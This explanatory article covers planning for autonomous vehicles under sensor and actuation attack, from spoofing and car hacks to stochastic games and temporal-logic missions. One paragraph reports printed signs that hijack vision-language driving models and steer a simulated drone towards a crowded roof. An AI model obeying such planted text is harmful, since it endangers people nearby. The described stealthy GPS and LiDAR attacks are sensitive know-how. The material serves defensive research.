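# Planning for autonomous vehicles under attack in unknown, partly random environments

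## Where an attack can enter a vehicle's planning

An autonomous vehicle is a car, drone or ground robot that uses sensor data to choose its own movements. Its planner is the software that chooses a route, then a manoeuvre such as braking or overtaking, then a path exact enough for the motors and steering to follow. A standard stochastic planner treats everything that might go wrong, such as gusts, ice or a blurred image, as chance, and picks the plan with the best expected reward or the highest probability of success. A security-aware planner also allows for an opponent who falsifies the vehicle's readings or changes its commands. Research on these planners borrows from control theory, computer security and machine learning, and much of it uses drones and small robots on gridded maps, not cars.

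### One braking decision, from sensor to brake

A self-driving car that is following another vehicle has to decide whether to brake. Cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing laser pulses) scan the road. A satellite receiver, usually for GPS, and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, provide data on the car's own motion. Localisation software combines these readings into one estimate of the car's position, typically against a detailed map, because the car needs to locate itself to the lane, not just the street. Perception software detects the vehicle ahead, a tracker links the detections from one frame to the next, and a predictor extrapolates where that vehicle will be in a few seconds. The planner then commands braking if the predicted path conflicts with the car's own, and a controller converts the command into brake pressure.

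*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the same chain in ground robots and drones (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge"). Ground robots rely less on detailed maps and more on avoiding obstacles as they meet them. A drone needs inertial readings to stay level, and its low-level controller may run 400 times a second, so a false inertial reading can affect the rotors without passing through the route planner.

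An attacker can target a vehicle's sensing or its actuation. A sensing attack falsifies what the vehicle measures or is told. The usual example is spoofing, which feeds a receiver false signals. Jamming only blocks the true signals, as Gaur explains in *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*. Sensors are vulnerable partly for physical reasons. In *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace many attacks to sensors that respond to things they were not designed to measure. For instance, sound at the right pitch makes some motion sensors resonate and report movement that never happened. An actuation attack changes the commands on their way to the motors, brakes or steering.

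### What the planner has to work with

Planners use a simplified model of the vehicle and its surroundings. The state is everything about them that matters for the next decision. On a gridded map, it may be only the robot's cell and heading. An action is something the planner can order. Since the world is partly random, the same action from the same state can lead to different states. The model represents this with transition probabilities, written P(s′ | s, a), the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, a robot ordered north might go north nine times in ten and slide east or west otherwise.

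A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, and a reward or goal. A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, and solving an MDP means finding the policy that does best on average. An MDP has only one decision-maker, and adding the attacker as a second turns it into a stochastic game.

Under a sensing attack, the vehicle is in state s, but its sensor readings indicate another state ŝ, so the planner commands the action that would be right in ŝ. Under an actuation attack, the planner has the correct state and commands action a, but the wheels or rotors carry out a different action a′.

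The planner also does not know the transition probabilities, because nobody has measured how often this robot slips on this floor or what other drivers do at this junction. It has no direct way to tell whether someone is attacking, either. Each gap in knowledge makes the other worse. If a robot slides east three times in a row, the floor may be wetter than the model assumed, or someone may be altering the robot's commands. Without good estimates of how often the robot slides when there is no attack, the planner has no baseline for judging between the two.

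An intrusion detector raises an alarm when behaviour departs from what the model predicts. It has to tolerate some deviation, because chance alone would otherwise set off constant false alarms. A stealthy attack keeps its falsifications small or rare enough to stay within that tolerance.

### Why an attack is not just more noise

Treating attacks as extra randomness, by slightly raising the slip probabilities, can underestimate the risk because an attacker can choose when and in which direction to disturb the vehicle. For example, a robot makes a twenty-step trip down a corridor, and one step runs beside an open stairwell. A faulty wheel jolts the robot sideways on one step in twenty, left or right with equal chance. The probability that it falls down the stairs is 1/20 × 1/2, or 2.5%, and a standard stochastic planner may well accept that risk if the detour is long. An attacker who can cause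 one jolt per trip matches the faulty wheel's average rate, but can wait for the step beside the stairwell and push the robot towards it, so the robot falls on every trip.

An attacker who alters a vehicle's sensor readings can introduce errors that averaging cannot remove, because they all point the same way. Suppose a satellite receiver's sideways error is typically about a metre, random and independent between readings. For a parked car, averaging a hundred readings cuts the error to about 10 centimetres. But if an attacker adds 3 centimetres to the first reading, 6 to the second and so on, the hundredth is shifted by 3 metres, most of a lane's width, even though each step is small compared with the ordinary noise.

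Zhang and colleagues describe an attack, designed by Shen and colleagues, that falsifies GPS at the moments when its input can override more reliable sensors. The error starts small enough to get past a Kalman filter, the standard method for blending noisy measurements over time, and then grows until the car's path leaves the road.

### How far a false reading travels

Getting a false reading into a sensor is still a long way from moving the vehicle. To work out what lies between, Zhang and colleagues analysed 121 papers and drew what they call a System Error Propagation Graph for each attack. The graph has nodes for the attack itself (a fake laser return), for internal errors (a vehicle detected where there is none) and for physical consequences (hard braking, a collision, leaving the road). Each link carries a condition that must hold for the error to pass. The conditions refer to six attributes:

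- how precisely the attacker controls the error
- how reliably it persists from frame to frame
- how large it is
- whether the victim vehicle is moving
- whether the false value changes over time
- how close to the vehicle the effect appears

An attacker could use a laser to fake a vehicle ahead and make the car brake hard. To do this directly, the attacker must make the fake vehicle appear very close, which modern LiDAR makes difficult at under five metres. A longer route through the graph is easier. The fake vehicle appears at medium range, moves, and persists for many frames, so the tracker accepts it and the predictor forecasts that it will enter the car's path. The planner then brakes hard for a conflict that exists only in the forecast. Both routes also require the false LiDAR data to outweigh the camera data, which show an empty road.

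Six of the study's eight findings describe obstacles to attackers. Combining several sensors weakens an attack on any one of them, but researchers have rarely measured by how much; they tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a combined system. Weather, lighting and not knowing the victim's software make attacks less precise. Many attacks have to last over consecutive frames, and keeping a prediction wrong for six frames is much harder than for one. False objects force a reaction only when they appear close by, where they are hardest to fake. Simplified test systems leave out safeguards that real ones have. For example, one published attack depends on a forecast for a stationary car, which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, does not make. Indirect errors, such as a misread sign or a late detection, do harm only in particular traffic situations.

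The remaining two findings favour the attacker. Tracking and prediction can amplify a detection error, and a wrong estimate of the vehicle's position can cause errors in object detection, prediction and planning at once, because all three rely on it. On this evidence, falsifying the vehicle's position seems to be the most important sensing attack to defend a planner against.

The graphs also pointed to twelve attack vectors that earlier work had overlooked. The team tried out three, all on nuScenes, a collection of recorded real-world drives:

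- They flipped a nearby object's label between "car" and "motorcycle". After half a second the tracker discarded the car's track and its history, and the predictor had no forecast for it.
- They delayed the LiDAR data by one second. The software that merges LiDAR with camera images then missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. The predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards it.

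In each test, the researchers put the error into the data themselves. The results therefore support the claim that one internal error can lead to another, but they don't show whether an attacker at the roadside could cause the first error. A recording also cannot show whether the car would have braked or crashed.

The other nine vectors are still theoretical. Three would use LiDAR or physical objects to confuse tracking or classification, and a fourth would do so by blurring the camera. Another would chain together errors in detection, tracking and prediction. Two would attack a pair of sensors at once, either camera and LiDAR or satellite receiver and inertial unit, so that neither sensor could correct the other. Of the last two, one would place false objects where they exploit the planner's caution, and the other would carry out a series of different attacks over a longer period.

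Fifteen specialists in vehicle security each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect of accuracy, but only 53% rated the treatment of uncertainty favourably. This limits the graphs' use in planning, because they show only whether an error can get through, and an MDP also requires the probability that it will.

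The study does not cover driving systems built on vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Their ability to read makes them vulnerable to another kind of attack. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, reports that a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz redirected such systems with printed signs. According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the signs worked in 81.8% of tests on a driving model called DriveLM, and led a simulated drone to choose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time. The team used simulations and a miniature car, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the signs would work on full-size vehicles in traffic.

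### What has happened to real vehicles

Satellite spoofing is the attack with the most evidence from outside the laboratory. El Mostrador's *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS* (2026), drawing on BBC reporting, describes a Royal Air Force aircraft carrying the British defence secretary over Estonia in May 2026. Its transponder suddenly showed it 300 kilometres away, moving at 11 km/h above a lake near St Petersburg, and the pilots switched to an older, less precise navigation system. The consultancy SkAI Data Services counted 17,243 cases in the Baltic region in 2024 and 59,447 in 2025.

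A drone has no pilot on board to notice that its reported position doesn't match the terrain below. Russian spoofing probably explains why Ukrainian drones strayed into Finnish, Latvian, Lithuanian and Estonian airspace, according to OKO.press' *Elektroniczne ataki z Królewca*. Mediafax's *Rusia a găsit o modalitate de a direcționa dronele către Europa*, a summary of reporting by The Telegraph, says false signals placed the drones much deeper inside Russia than they really were, so they turned west. If that account is right, the drones responded correctly to a false position.

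Evidence from roads is thinner. RNTF's *Highway thieves are spoofing GPS to steal millions in data center-bound cargo* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report from October, but cargo theft does not by itself prove that anyone can redirect an automated truck. Researchers have fooled LiDAR on real vehicles, though none of the following three studies tested highway speeds. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) produced position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms during experiments on ground vehicles. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide objects from a moving car's LiDAR and succeeded in 167 of 200 attempts, with the car below 10 km/h and the attacker within 4 metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested its mirror-based deception on roads at low speed, in clear and dry weather.

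The classic case of an attack through commands is the Jeep Cherokee that Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over remotely in 2015. SecurityWeek reported that they could kill the engine and disable the brakes, and Fortune (2015) confirms that researchers shut off an engine over the internet while someone was driving the car. The manufacturer recalled 1,416,709 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that about 80% had received the fix by July 2016.

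Ten years after the Jeep hack, the Budapest firm PCAutomotive took remote control of a 2020 Nissan Leaf's steering in a similar attack. One researcher turned the steering wheel from a laptop while two others rode in the car, and this worked even when the car was moving (Glon, 2025, *Hackers Manage To Take Control of Nissan Leaf’s Steering Remotely*). Nissan had confirmed the findings in January 2024 (SecurityWeek, 2025, *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover*). The attack did not reach the throttle or brakes (Centro, 2025, *Hackers Figure Out How To Remote Control Nissan Leaf Over The Internet*). Both the Jeep and the Leaf had human drivers, so neither case tested how an automated planner responds when the wheels no longer follow its commands.

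Newer intrusions have not gone as far. In November 2026, Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default "admin" password* reported that researchers could locate and unlock customers' cars and start or stop their engines, as the owner's app can. Both companies fixed the flaw about two hours after hearing of it. The same month, Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation* covered a laboratory demonstration on a Volkswagen ID.4 that reached the heating, wipers and sunroof. Volkswagen denies there was ever a safety risk.

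## Modelling the attacker as a second decision-maker

Before a planner can allow for an attacker, its designer has to describe one in a threat model. The threat model specifies which channel the attacker can reach, how large or frequent the attacker's changes can be, what the attacker knows, who moves first, and whether the attacker has to avoid detection. The planner then searches for the policy that does best against the most harmful attacker who fits this description, so each part of the threat model can change the route.

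### What the designer has to decide

The planner can correct the vehicle's course after every tampered step of an actuation attack, but under a sensing attack it has to plan for every position that fits the readings, which takes much more computation. The models in this section mostly concern actuation attacks. Niu and Clark (2019), in *Optimal Secure Control with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, model the two common kinds. An attacker who injects false data adds an error to the command that the motors receive. An attacker who blocks commands multiplies them by 0 or 1, so the motors receive either nothing or the true command.

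The model also specifies how large the attacker's input can be. In Niu and Clark's simulated delivery drone, the planner can command a speed of up to 0.3 along each axis, the attacker can add or subtract up to 0.2, and random disturbance can add or subtract another 0.05. At full command, the drone still advances at 0.05 in the worst case. If the attacker's limit were 0.3, the attacker could cancel any command, and no policy could guarantee a delivery.

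A designer can instead limit how often the attacker acts, as with the one jolt per trip beside the stairwell. *Secure Planning Against Stealthy Attacks via Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic, 2020) sets no limit on the size of the attacker's changes and lets the attacker replace any command with any other. The constraint on the attacker comes from the intrusion detector.

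Both teams assume a well-informed attacker. Bozkurt and colleagues' attacker knows the controller and the detector in full. Niu and Clark's attacker can watch the vehicle for as long as it takes to work out its policy before choosing an attack. This is plausible for a delivery drone that flies the same routes every day, since an observer can watch it repeatedly. If the real attacker knows less than assumed, the guarantee still holds because that attacker can do no more harm, although the plan may be more cautious than necessary.

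Stealth affects how much room the vehicle needs. In one of Bozkurt and colleagues' simulations, a robot on a 7 × 9 grid patrols between two cells and eventually has to remain inside a safe region. The detector goes on high alert after two unexpected moves in a row. Only one cell lies between the two patrol points, and all the cells around it are safe, yet the planner takes a much longer path. From that middle cell, the attacker could order two pushes east, each of which works with probability 0.8, and the robot would be outside the safe region with probability 0.64 before the alert could prevent it. In three of the first four cells of the robot's most likely path, the attacker's best choice is to do nothing and save the two pushes for a place where they matter.

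The attacker also has to decide how much detection matters, and Bozkurt and colleagues model two cases. An attacker who wants to stay hidden above all else will give up many chances to do harm. One who only wants the mission to fail will accept detection if a final attack is likely to end it, so the planner has to keep the vehicle away from danger even after detecting the attack.

### Three models and their equations

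Each of the following models gives every state a value V(s), which here is the probability of completing the mission from state s. V is 1 once the mission is complete and 0 once it has failed. In an MDP, where only chance opposes the vehicle, the values satisfy

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

For each action a, the planner averages the values of the states the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest average. This is the Bellman equation. A computer can solve it by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side to every state until the values settle. If the vehicle collects rewards along the way, the equation also has a reward term r(s, a), and a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

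A robust MDP is for a designer who does not know the transition probabilities exactly. It replaces the single distribution P with an uncertainty set U(s, a), which contains every distribution the designer considers possible. The robot might slip somewhere between 5% and 20% of the time, for example. The planner assumes the worst member of the set:

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σₛ′ p(s′) V(s′), where p ranges over U(s, a)

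The worst case can be found by solving a small separate problem at each state and action, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) explains. This works only if the worst case in one place doesn't restrict the worst case elsewhere, an assumption called rectangularity. Without some such assumption, the problem is NP-hard, according to *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025), so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. But the assumption makes the plan more pessimistic, because it allows every patch of floor to be at its most slippery at once.

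In a stochastic game, the attacker chooses an action x, and the next state depends on both choices:

V(s) = maxₐ minₓ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, x) V(s′)

Under the max-min objective, the planner maximises the probability of success and the attacker minimises it. The value at the starting state is the worst-case probability of success.

The last two equations look alike because they describe nearly the same problem. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, shows how to rewrite a rectangular robust MDP as a stochastic game whose second player picks transition probabilities. Satia and Lave had already noticed the resemblance in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs. In practice, the designer uses an uncertainty set to cover what nobody has measured and an action set to cover what the attacker can do. A vehicle under attack in an unknown environment faces both. If its planner minimises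 over both sets at once, it treats unmeasured conditions, such as how slippery the floor is, as if the attacker controlled them.

A game can also describe an attacker whose options change during the trip. To do this, the designer adds information such as the number of attacks left or the detector's alarm level to the state. Each cell of the map then appears several times in the model, once for each value of the added information, and the planner may choose a different action in each copy.

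### Who moves first

The game equation above describes a turn-based game, in which the attacker sees the planner's action and then responds. This suits an attacker who intercepts each command between the planner and the motors, reads it and replaces it, as in Bozkurt and colleagues' model. The planner gains nothing by being unpredictable, because the attacker sees each action before responding.

In a simultaneous game, which Niu and Clark call concurrent, the attacker has to act before seeing the command. The planner can now benefit from choosing at random. If m(a) is the probability with which it picks action a, the equation becomes

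V(s) = maxₘ minₓ Σₐ m(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, x) V(s′)

The attacker knows the probabilities m but not the outcome of the draw. Given m, at least one of the attacker's actions is as harmful as any random mixture of them, so the search in the equation can be limited to single actions x.

Niu and Clark illustrate the difference with a robot that has to move one cell to the right. At each step, the controller and the attacker both choose "move" or "stay". If the controller always chooses "move", the attacker always chooses "stay", and the robot never leaves its cell. They argue that if the controller instead tosses a fair coin to choose, the robot moves with probability 1/2 at each step.

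The printed rules need a small correction for this to be true. Under them, the robot stays where it is when both choices are "stay", so an attacker who always chose "stay" would block the coin-tossing robot too. The result holds if the robot advances whenever the two choices match, because the attacker must then guess the command to block it.

Suppose the controller chooses "move" with probability m under the repaired rule. The attacker picks the answer less likely to match, so the robot advances with probability equal to the smaller of m and 1 − m. This probability is largest at m = 1/2. A blocked robot is back where it started, so the value satisfies V = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × V, which gives V = 1. After ten steps, the robot has about a one in a thousand chance of still being stuck. In the turn-based version, the attacker sees each command and answers with the opposite, so V = 0 whether or not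 the controller randomizes.

Niu and Clark's planner commits to its policy first, and the attacker studies it before responding, an arrangement known as a Stackelberg game. In the robot's case, an attacker who knows about the coin does no better than one who doesn't. More generally, when one side's gain is the other's loss and the moves are simultaneous, the planner can guarantee the same best value whether or not it reveals its probabilities. It only has to keep the individual draws secret. An attacker who can predict the vehicle's random number generator can choose its action already knowing the vehicle's, as in the turn-based game.

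Grand-Clément finds the same split in robust MDPs. If the imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities after seeing the action, an optimal policy needs only one fixed action per state. If the opponent picks them without seeing it, the best policy may have to randomise. Extra information never hurts the attacker, so a designer who is unsure which case applies can use the turn-based model and get a guarantee that holds in both. That guarantee can be much weaker, though, and for the robot above the turn-based model changes certain success to certain failure.

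### Two routes past a hazard

An invented example shows how the choice of model changes a route. A robot can reach its goal by a short route or a long one. The short route has two steps beside a hazard, and the robot survives each step with probability 0.95 if nobody attacks and 0.2 if somebody does. The long route has six steps farther from the hazard, and the robot survives each step with probability 0.97 if nobody attacks and 0.9 if somebody does.

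Without an attack, the short route succeeds with probability 0.95² = 0.9025 and the long one with probability 0.97⁶ = 0.833, so a standard stochastic planner takes the short route. If the attacker strikes at every step, these probabilities fall to 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the worst-case planner takes the long route. A robust MDP gives the same answer as the game if its uncertainty sets for the success probability of each step run from 0.2 to 0.95 on the short route and from 0.9 to 0.97 on the long one.

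If the designer underestimates the attacker, the plan barely changes and the guarantee is false. If the designer assumes that an attack lowers the survival probability by only 0.02 per step, the planner calculates 0.93² = 0.865 for the short route and 0.95⁶ = 0.735 for the long one. It still chooses the short route and reports a worst case of 0.865, when the true figure is 0.04. One warning sign is a worst-case probability that hardly differs from the probability without an attack.

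Overestimating the attacker's strength can make a plan riskier. Suppose the designer assumes an attack cuts the chance of survival to 0.2 on every step of both routes. The long route's worst-case chance of survival drops to 0.2⁶, or less than 0.0001. The planner then goes back to the short route because it has fewer steps, even though that route leads straight to the hazard.

When the attacker is strong enough, max-min planning stops giving any guidance. Abate and colleagues give an example with two states, only the second of which earns a reward. One action reaches it with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so every policy scores zero and max-min cannot rank them, although the second action is better for every other value of ξ. They break the tie by choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one for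 which no other policy does at least as well in every case and better in some. Finding such a policy takes little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

Niu and Clark measured how much ignoring the attacker lowers the probability of success. Their drone had to visit three destinations in order and return home, on a map of 400 cells with obstacles. Across eight starting points, that probability was between 0.17 and 0.61 for the policy that ignored the attacker and between 0.49 and 0.90 for the security-aware policy. The simulated attacker behaved as the planner's model assumed, so this is about the most favourable comparison for the security-aware policy.

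### Is worst-case planning too cautious?

Many researchers think that planning for the worst case is too cautious. Abate and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not respond to the drone's policy, so a planner that always assumes the most harmful wind may be needlessly careful. *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025) calls a planner with a fixed set of possible threats "often overly conservative", and tests it against one that updates the set during the mission.

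The wind argument does not apply to an attacker, because an attacker responds to the policy. But most trips have no attacker, and on those trips caution lowers the completion rate without any benefit. In the two-route example, when nobody attacks, the worst-case planner completes 83 trips in 100 and the standard planner completes 90. Whether losing those seven trips is acceptable depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm the attacker can actually do, and a plain max-min calculation does not include the likelihood of an attack.

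A planner can keep the worst-case assumption but limit the attacker more realistically. An attack budget caps the number of attacks per trip. Let V(s, k) be the value in state s when the attacker has k attacks left. At each step, the attacker either leaves the command alone, which keeps k the same, or attacks, which lowers k by one. A stealth limit works like a budget that refills, because the attacker can attack again once the detector has recorded enough normal behaviour.

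The designer can also put a probability on the attack. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, assume that an attacker takes control at each step with probability q. The value of the next state is then a blend:

(1 − q) × value of the best action + q × value of the worst action

The model is an ordinary MDP when q = 0. When q = 1, the attacker is always in control and the planner's choices have no effect, so useful values of q are well below 1.

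The table applies both ideas to the two routes. In the last two rows, each step comes under attack independently with the given probability.

| Attacker | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.903 | 0.833 | Short |
| One attack per trip | 0.190 | 0.773 | Long |
| Attacks every step | 0.040 | 0.531 | Long |
| 1% chance of attack at each step | 0.888 | 0.829 | Short |
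| 10% chance of attack at each step | 0.766 | 0.798 | Long |

A budget of a single attack is enough to make the long route better, but the guarantee rises from 0.531 to 0.773, which could decide whether an operator lets the robot go at all. With random attacks, the choice depends on the probability. (The break-even point for an attacker who is either present for the whole trip or absent comes later, with the tests.)

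Klima and colleagues saw the same shift in a simulated robot crossing a grid with puddles, where the robot lost 1 point for each move and 100 for each puddle. With q at 0, the robot took a six-step path. At 1% the path still had six steps but ran further from the puddles, and at 10% it had eight. They also tested policies trained for a 10% attack probability when the true probability was anywhere from 2.5% to 20%. In most cases, these policies still did better than methods that ignored attacks. This suggests that a rough estimate may be good enough, at least when attacks arrive at random. A budget is a better model of an attacker who waits for the worst moment.

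A more ambitious approach is to learn how the attacker behaves. Ružejnikov and Guy (2026), in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, use a "threatened MDP", a model that Gallego and colleagues proposed in 2018. It includes the attacker's actions explicitly, as a stochastic game does, but does not assume that the attacker plays well. The planner keeps a belief b(x | s), its estimate of how likely the attacker is to choose action x in state s, and uses it in place of the minimum:

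V(s) = Σₓ b(x | s) maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, x) [r(s, a, x, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The planner forms its belief by counting the attacker's past actions in each state, starting each possible action at a count of one. If the attacker has two options in some state and has blocked 8 of 10 commands there, the planner puts the chance of another block at 9/12, or 75%.

The equation picks the best action separately for each attacker move, as if the planner could see that move first, although in the model both sides move at once. It therefore tends to overestimate the value of future states. In the matching game above, a planner with a 50/50 belief would expect to advance at every step, when its real chance of advancing is 1/2. The rule for choosing the current action avoids this error because it averages over the attacker's moves before picking.

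Ružejnikov and Guy tested the method in a game on a 7 × 7 grid, in which two agents race for two coins and 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. An agent wins by taking both coins, and most games end in a draw. Against an opponent that learned without modelling its rival, the planner won 41% of games and lost 1% when given the transition probabilities, and won 27% and lost 4% when it had to learn them. Against a simple program that always headed for the nearest coin, it won 17% and lost 13% when given the probabilities, but won only 5% and lost 16% when it had to learn them. The program was given the coins' locations, while the planner had to find them, which accounts for some of the planner's weaker results against it. The results still suggest that modelling the opponent helps much less when the planner has not yet learned how its environment behaves.

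The experiment did not include game-theoretic planners, so it cannot show whether a learned belief does better than max-min. The method also assumes that the planner sees what the attacker did after every step, but a stealthy attacker's main aim is to hide this. Even if every attack were visible, an attacker could behave harmlessly for a hundred trips, bring the planner's estimated probability of an attack close to zero, and then attack on the next one.

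## Writing the mission and the alarm rule as one objective

In the game equations, a state is worth 1 once the vehicle has completed its mission and 0 once the mission has failed. This is easy to apply when a robot only has to reach a goal cell. It is harder when the robot has to collect a parcel and take it to a customer, because reaching the customer's door counts as success only if the robot has the parcel. The planner therefore needs an exact definition of the mission and a record of the vehicle's progress. If the attacker also has to avoid an alarm, the planner needs the alarm rule in the same form so that one calculation can cover both.

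### Missions as formulas

Much of this research states missions in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for requirements over time, which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking computer programs. An LTL formula starts from simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the car is in the junction" or "the battery is low". It combines them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with four operators about time:

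- ○a ("next"): a is true at the next step
- ◇a ("eventually"): a is true now or at some later step
- □a ("always"): a is true now and at every later step
- a U b ("until"): b becomes true at some step, and a is true at every step before that

A few short combinations cover many driving and delivery tasks.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter the oncoming lane | □¬oncoming |
| Stay out of the junction until the light is green | ¬junction U green |
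| Whenever the battery is low, get to a charger later | □(low → ◇charger) |
| Keep returning to the depot | □◇depot |
| End up at home and stay there | ◇□home |

The order of ¬ and □ changes what a formula requires. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe an office robot that must stay off an epoxy floor, but their printed formula includes the equivalent of ¬□epoxy, which only forbids the robot from staying on the epoxy forever. The formula that keeps it off the epoxy altogether is □¬epoxy.

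Niu and Clark use □◇(dest1 ∧ ◇(dest2 ∧ ◇dest3)) for a drone that should patrol three regions in a fixed order. A drone that repeatedly visited the regions in the order 3, 2, 1 would also satisfy this formula, because after each visit to region 1 it eventually reaches region 2, and after that region 3.

Even a formula that matches the designer's words can have a strange best policy. In *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a robot has the task ◇□charging, meaning it should get to a charger and stay there. One action at the entrance always gets it to the charger eventually, but the attacker can then move it to a workspace with no charger, so the worst-case success probability is 0. The other action has a one in ten chance of leaving the robot stuck at the charger, where the attacker can't move it either, so the best policy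 is to choose that action.

Designers don't have to write LTL formulas by hand. Tumova and colleagues list tools that translate structured English, language models that translate ordinary sentences, and methods that learn a formula from examples of good behaviour. LTL counts steps rather than seconds, which is a limitation for vehicles. Signal temporal logic, a related language, adds deadlines and measures how narrowly a vehicle met or missed a requirement. However, no algorithm can solve every planning problem in signal temporal logic, whereas LTL planning problems are usually solvable in principle.

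### From a formula to an automaton

An automaton keeps the record of progress. It has a finite number of states and moves between them according to what is true in each cell the vehicle enters. Software can translate any LTL formula into one. For example, a delivery robot might have the mission

◇(pickup ∧ ◇customer) ∧ □¬stairs

The robot has to reach the pickup point, then the customer, and never enter the stairwell. An automaton with four states is enough to track this. Each row of the table gives the robot's progress so far, and the entries give its progress after it enters the next cell.

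| Progress so far | Pickup point | Customer's door | Stairwell | Any other cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No parcel | Has parcel | No parcel | Failed | No parcel |
| Has parcel | Has parcel | Delivered | Failed | Has parcel |
| Delivered | Delivered | Delivered | Failed | Delivered |
| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The formula requires the robot to avoid the stairwell forever, even after the delivery, so a robot that falls down the stairs on its way back fails the mission.

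LTL formulas describe endless sequences of steps, so the automaton needs a rule for judging an endless run. Niu and Clark use a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of sets (C, B). A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it visits C only finitely often and B infinitely often. The delivery mission needs one pair, with "Failed" in C and "Delivered" in B. For ◇□home, C would contain "away" and B would contain "home". The vehicle may then leave home any finite number of times, but it must eventually stay there.

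When chance or an opponent affects the outcome, the automaton generally has to be deterministic, meaning that the vehicle's history determines the automaton's current state. In a fully predictable world, a planner can use a simpler automaton that guesses. For ◇□home, the automaton guesses the moment from which the vehicle will stay home forever, and the planner chooses a path that makes the guess correct. If a gust or an attacker can later push the vehicle out of its home cell, the planner cannot guarantee that the guess will be correct.

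A deterministic automaton can be very large. In the worst case, its size is double-exponential in the length of the formula. Growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ gives 65,536 states for n = 4 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Real missions can need far fewer, and the delivery mission in Niu and Clark's drone test needed only five. Designers can also restrict themselves to simpler formulas, such as those for missions that a finite stretch of behaviour can settle. "Reach the depot, then the customer" is one such mission, since it has no requirement that lasts for ever.

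### The product game

The product game combines the stochastic game with the automaton. Each of its states is a pair (s, q), in which s is the vehicle's state and q is its progress. The probabilities come from the original game:

P((s′, q′) | (s, q), a, x) = P(s′ | s, a, x) if entering s′ changes the progress from q to q′, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the delivery robot works in a building with four cells. The pickup point is at the west end, the customer's door is at the east end, and a corridor joins them. An open stairwell is beside the corridor. The robot starts in the corridor without a parcel, and its trip ends if it falls down the stairs.

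Four cells and four levels of progress make 16 pairs, but only eight can occur. For instance, the robot is never at the pickup point with "No parcel", because entering that cell changes its progress to "Has parcel". The corridor appears in three of the eight: before the pickup, with the parcel on board, and after the delivery. The robot should go west in the first case and east in the second. A policy that always chose the same direction in the corridor could never complete the delivery, but a policy for the product game can, because it chooses an action for each pair.

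In this example, an attack changes commands only in the corridor. An attacked move gets the robot to the intended cell with probability 0.6, leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.3, and sends it down the stairs with probability 0.1. An attacked wait command carries the same 0.1 risk of a fall. The robot can wait safely at either end of the corridor.

### Solving the game with known probabilities

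Niu and Clark solve the product game for a designer who has the vehicle's equations of motion and can therefore estimate transition probabilities by simulation. For each cell and each combination of command and attack, their program draws random starting points, adds random disturbance, and estimates how likely the drone is to end up in each cell.

The program then looks for accepting states. These are the states from which the vehicle can keep the mission satisfied for ever, whatever the attacker does. The search starts with all the product states and works by elimination:

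1. Remove any command that some attack could turn into an exit from the remaining set.
2. Remove any state that has no commands left, along with every command that might lead to it.
3. Split what remains into groups in which every state is reachable from every other, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Keep the groups that meet the Rabin condition.

If the robot in the corridor example has already delivered the parcel, the corridor is removed because every command there risks a fall. The command to leave the customer's door is then removed too, because it leads to the corridor. Standing at the door remains an option, so "at the door, delivered" is an accepting state.

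Step 3 is weak against an attacker who blocks commands, one of the two kinds in Niu and Clark's model. Such an attacker could hold a patrolling robot at one end of its route forever. The robot would stay within its group of states but fail the patrol. The printed procedure appears to check only that some combination of commands and attacks connects the states. Against a blocking attacker, the designer needs to check that the vehicle can make progress under every attack.

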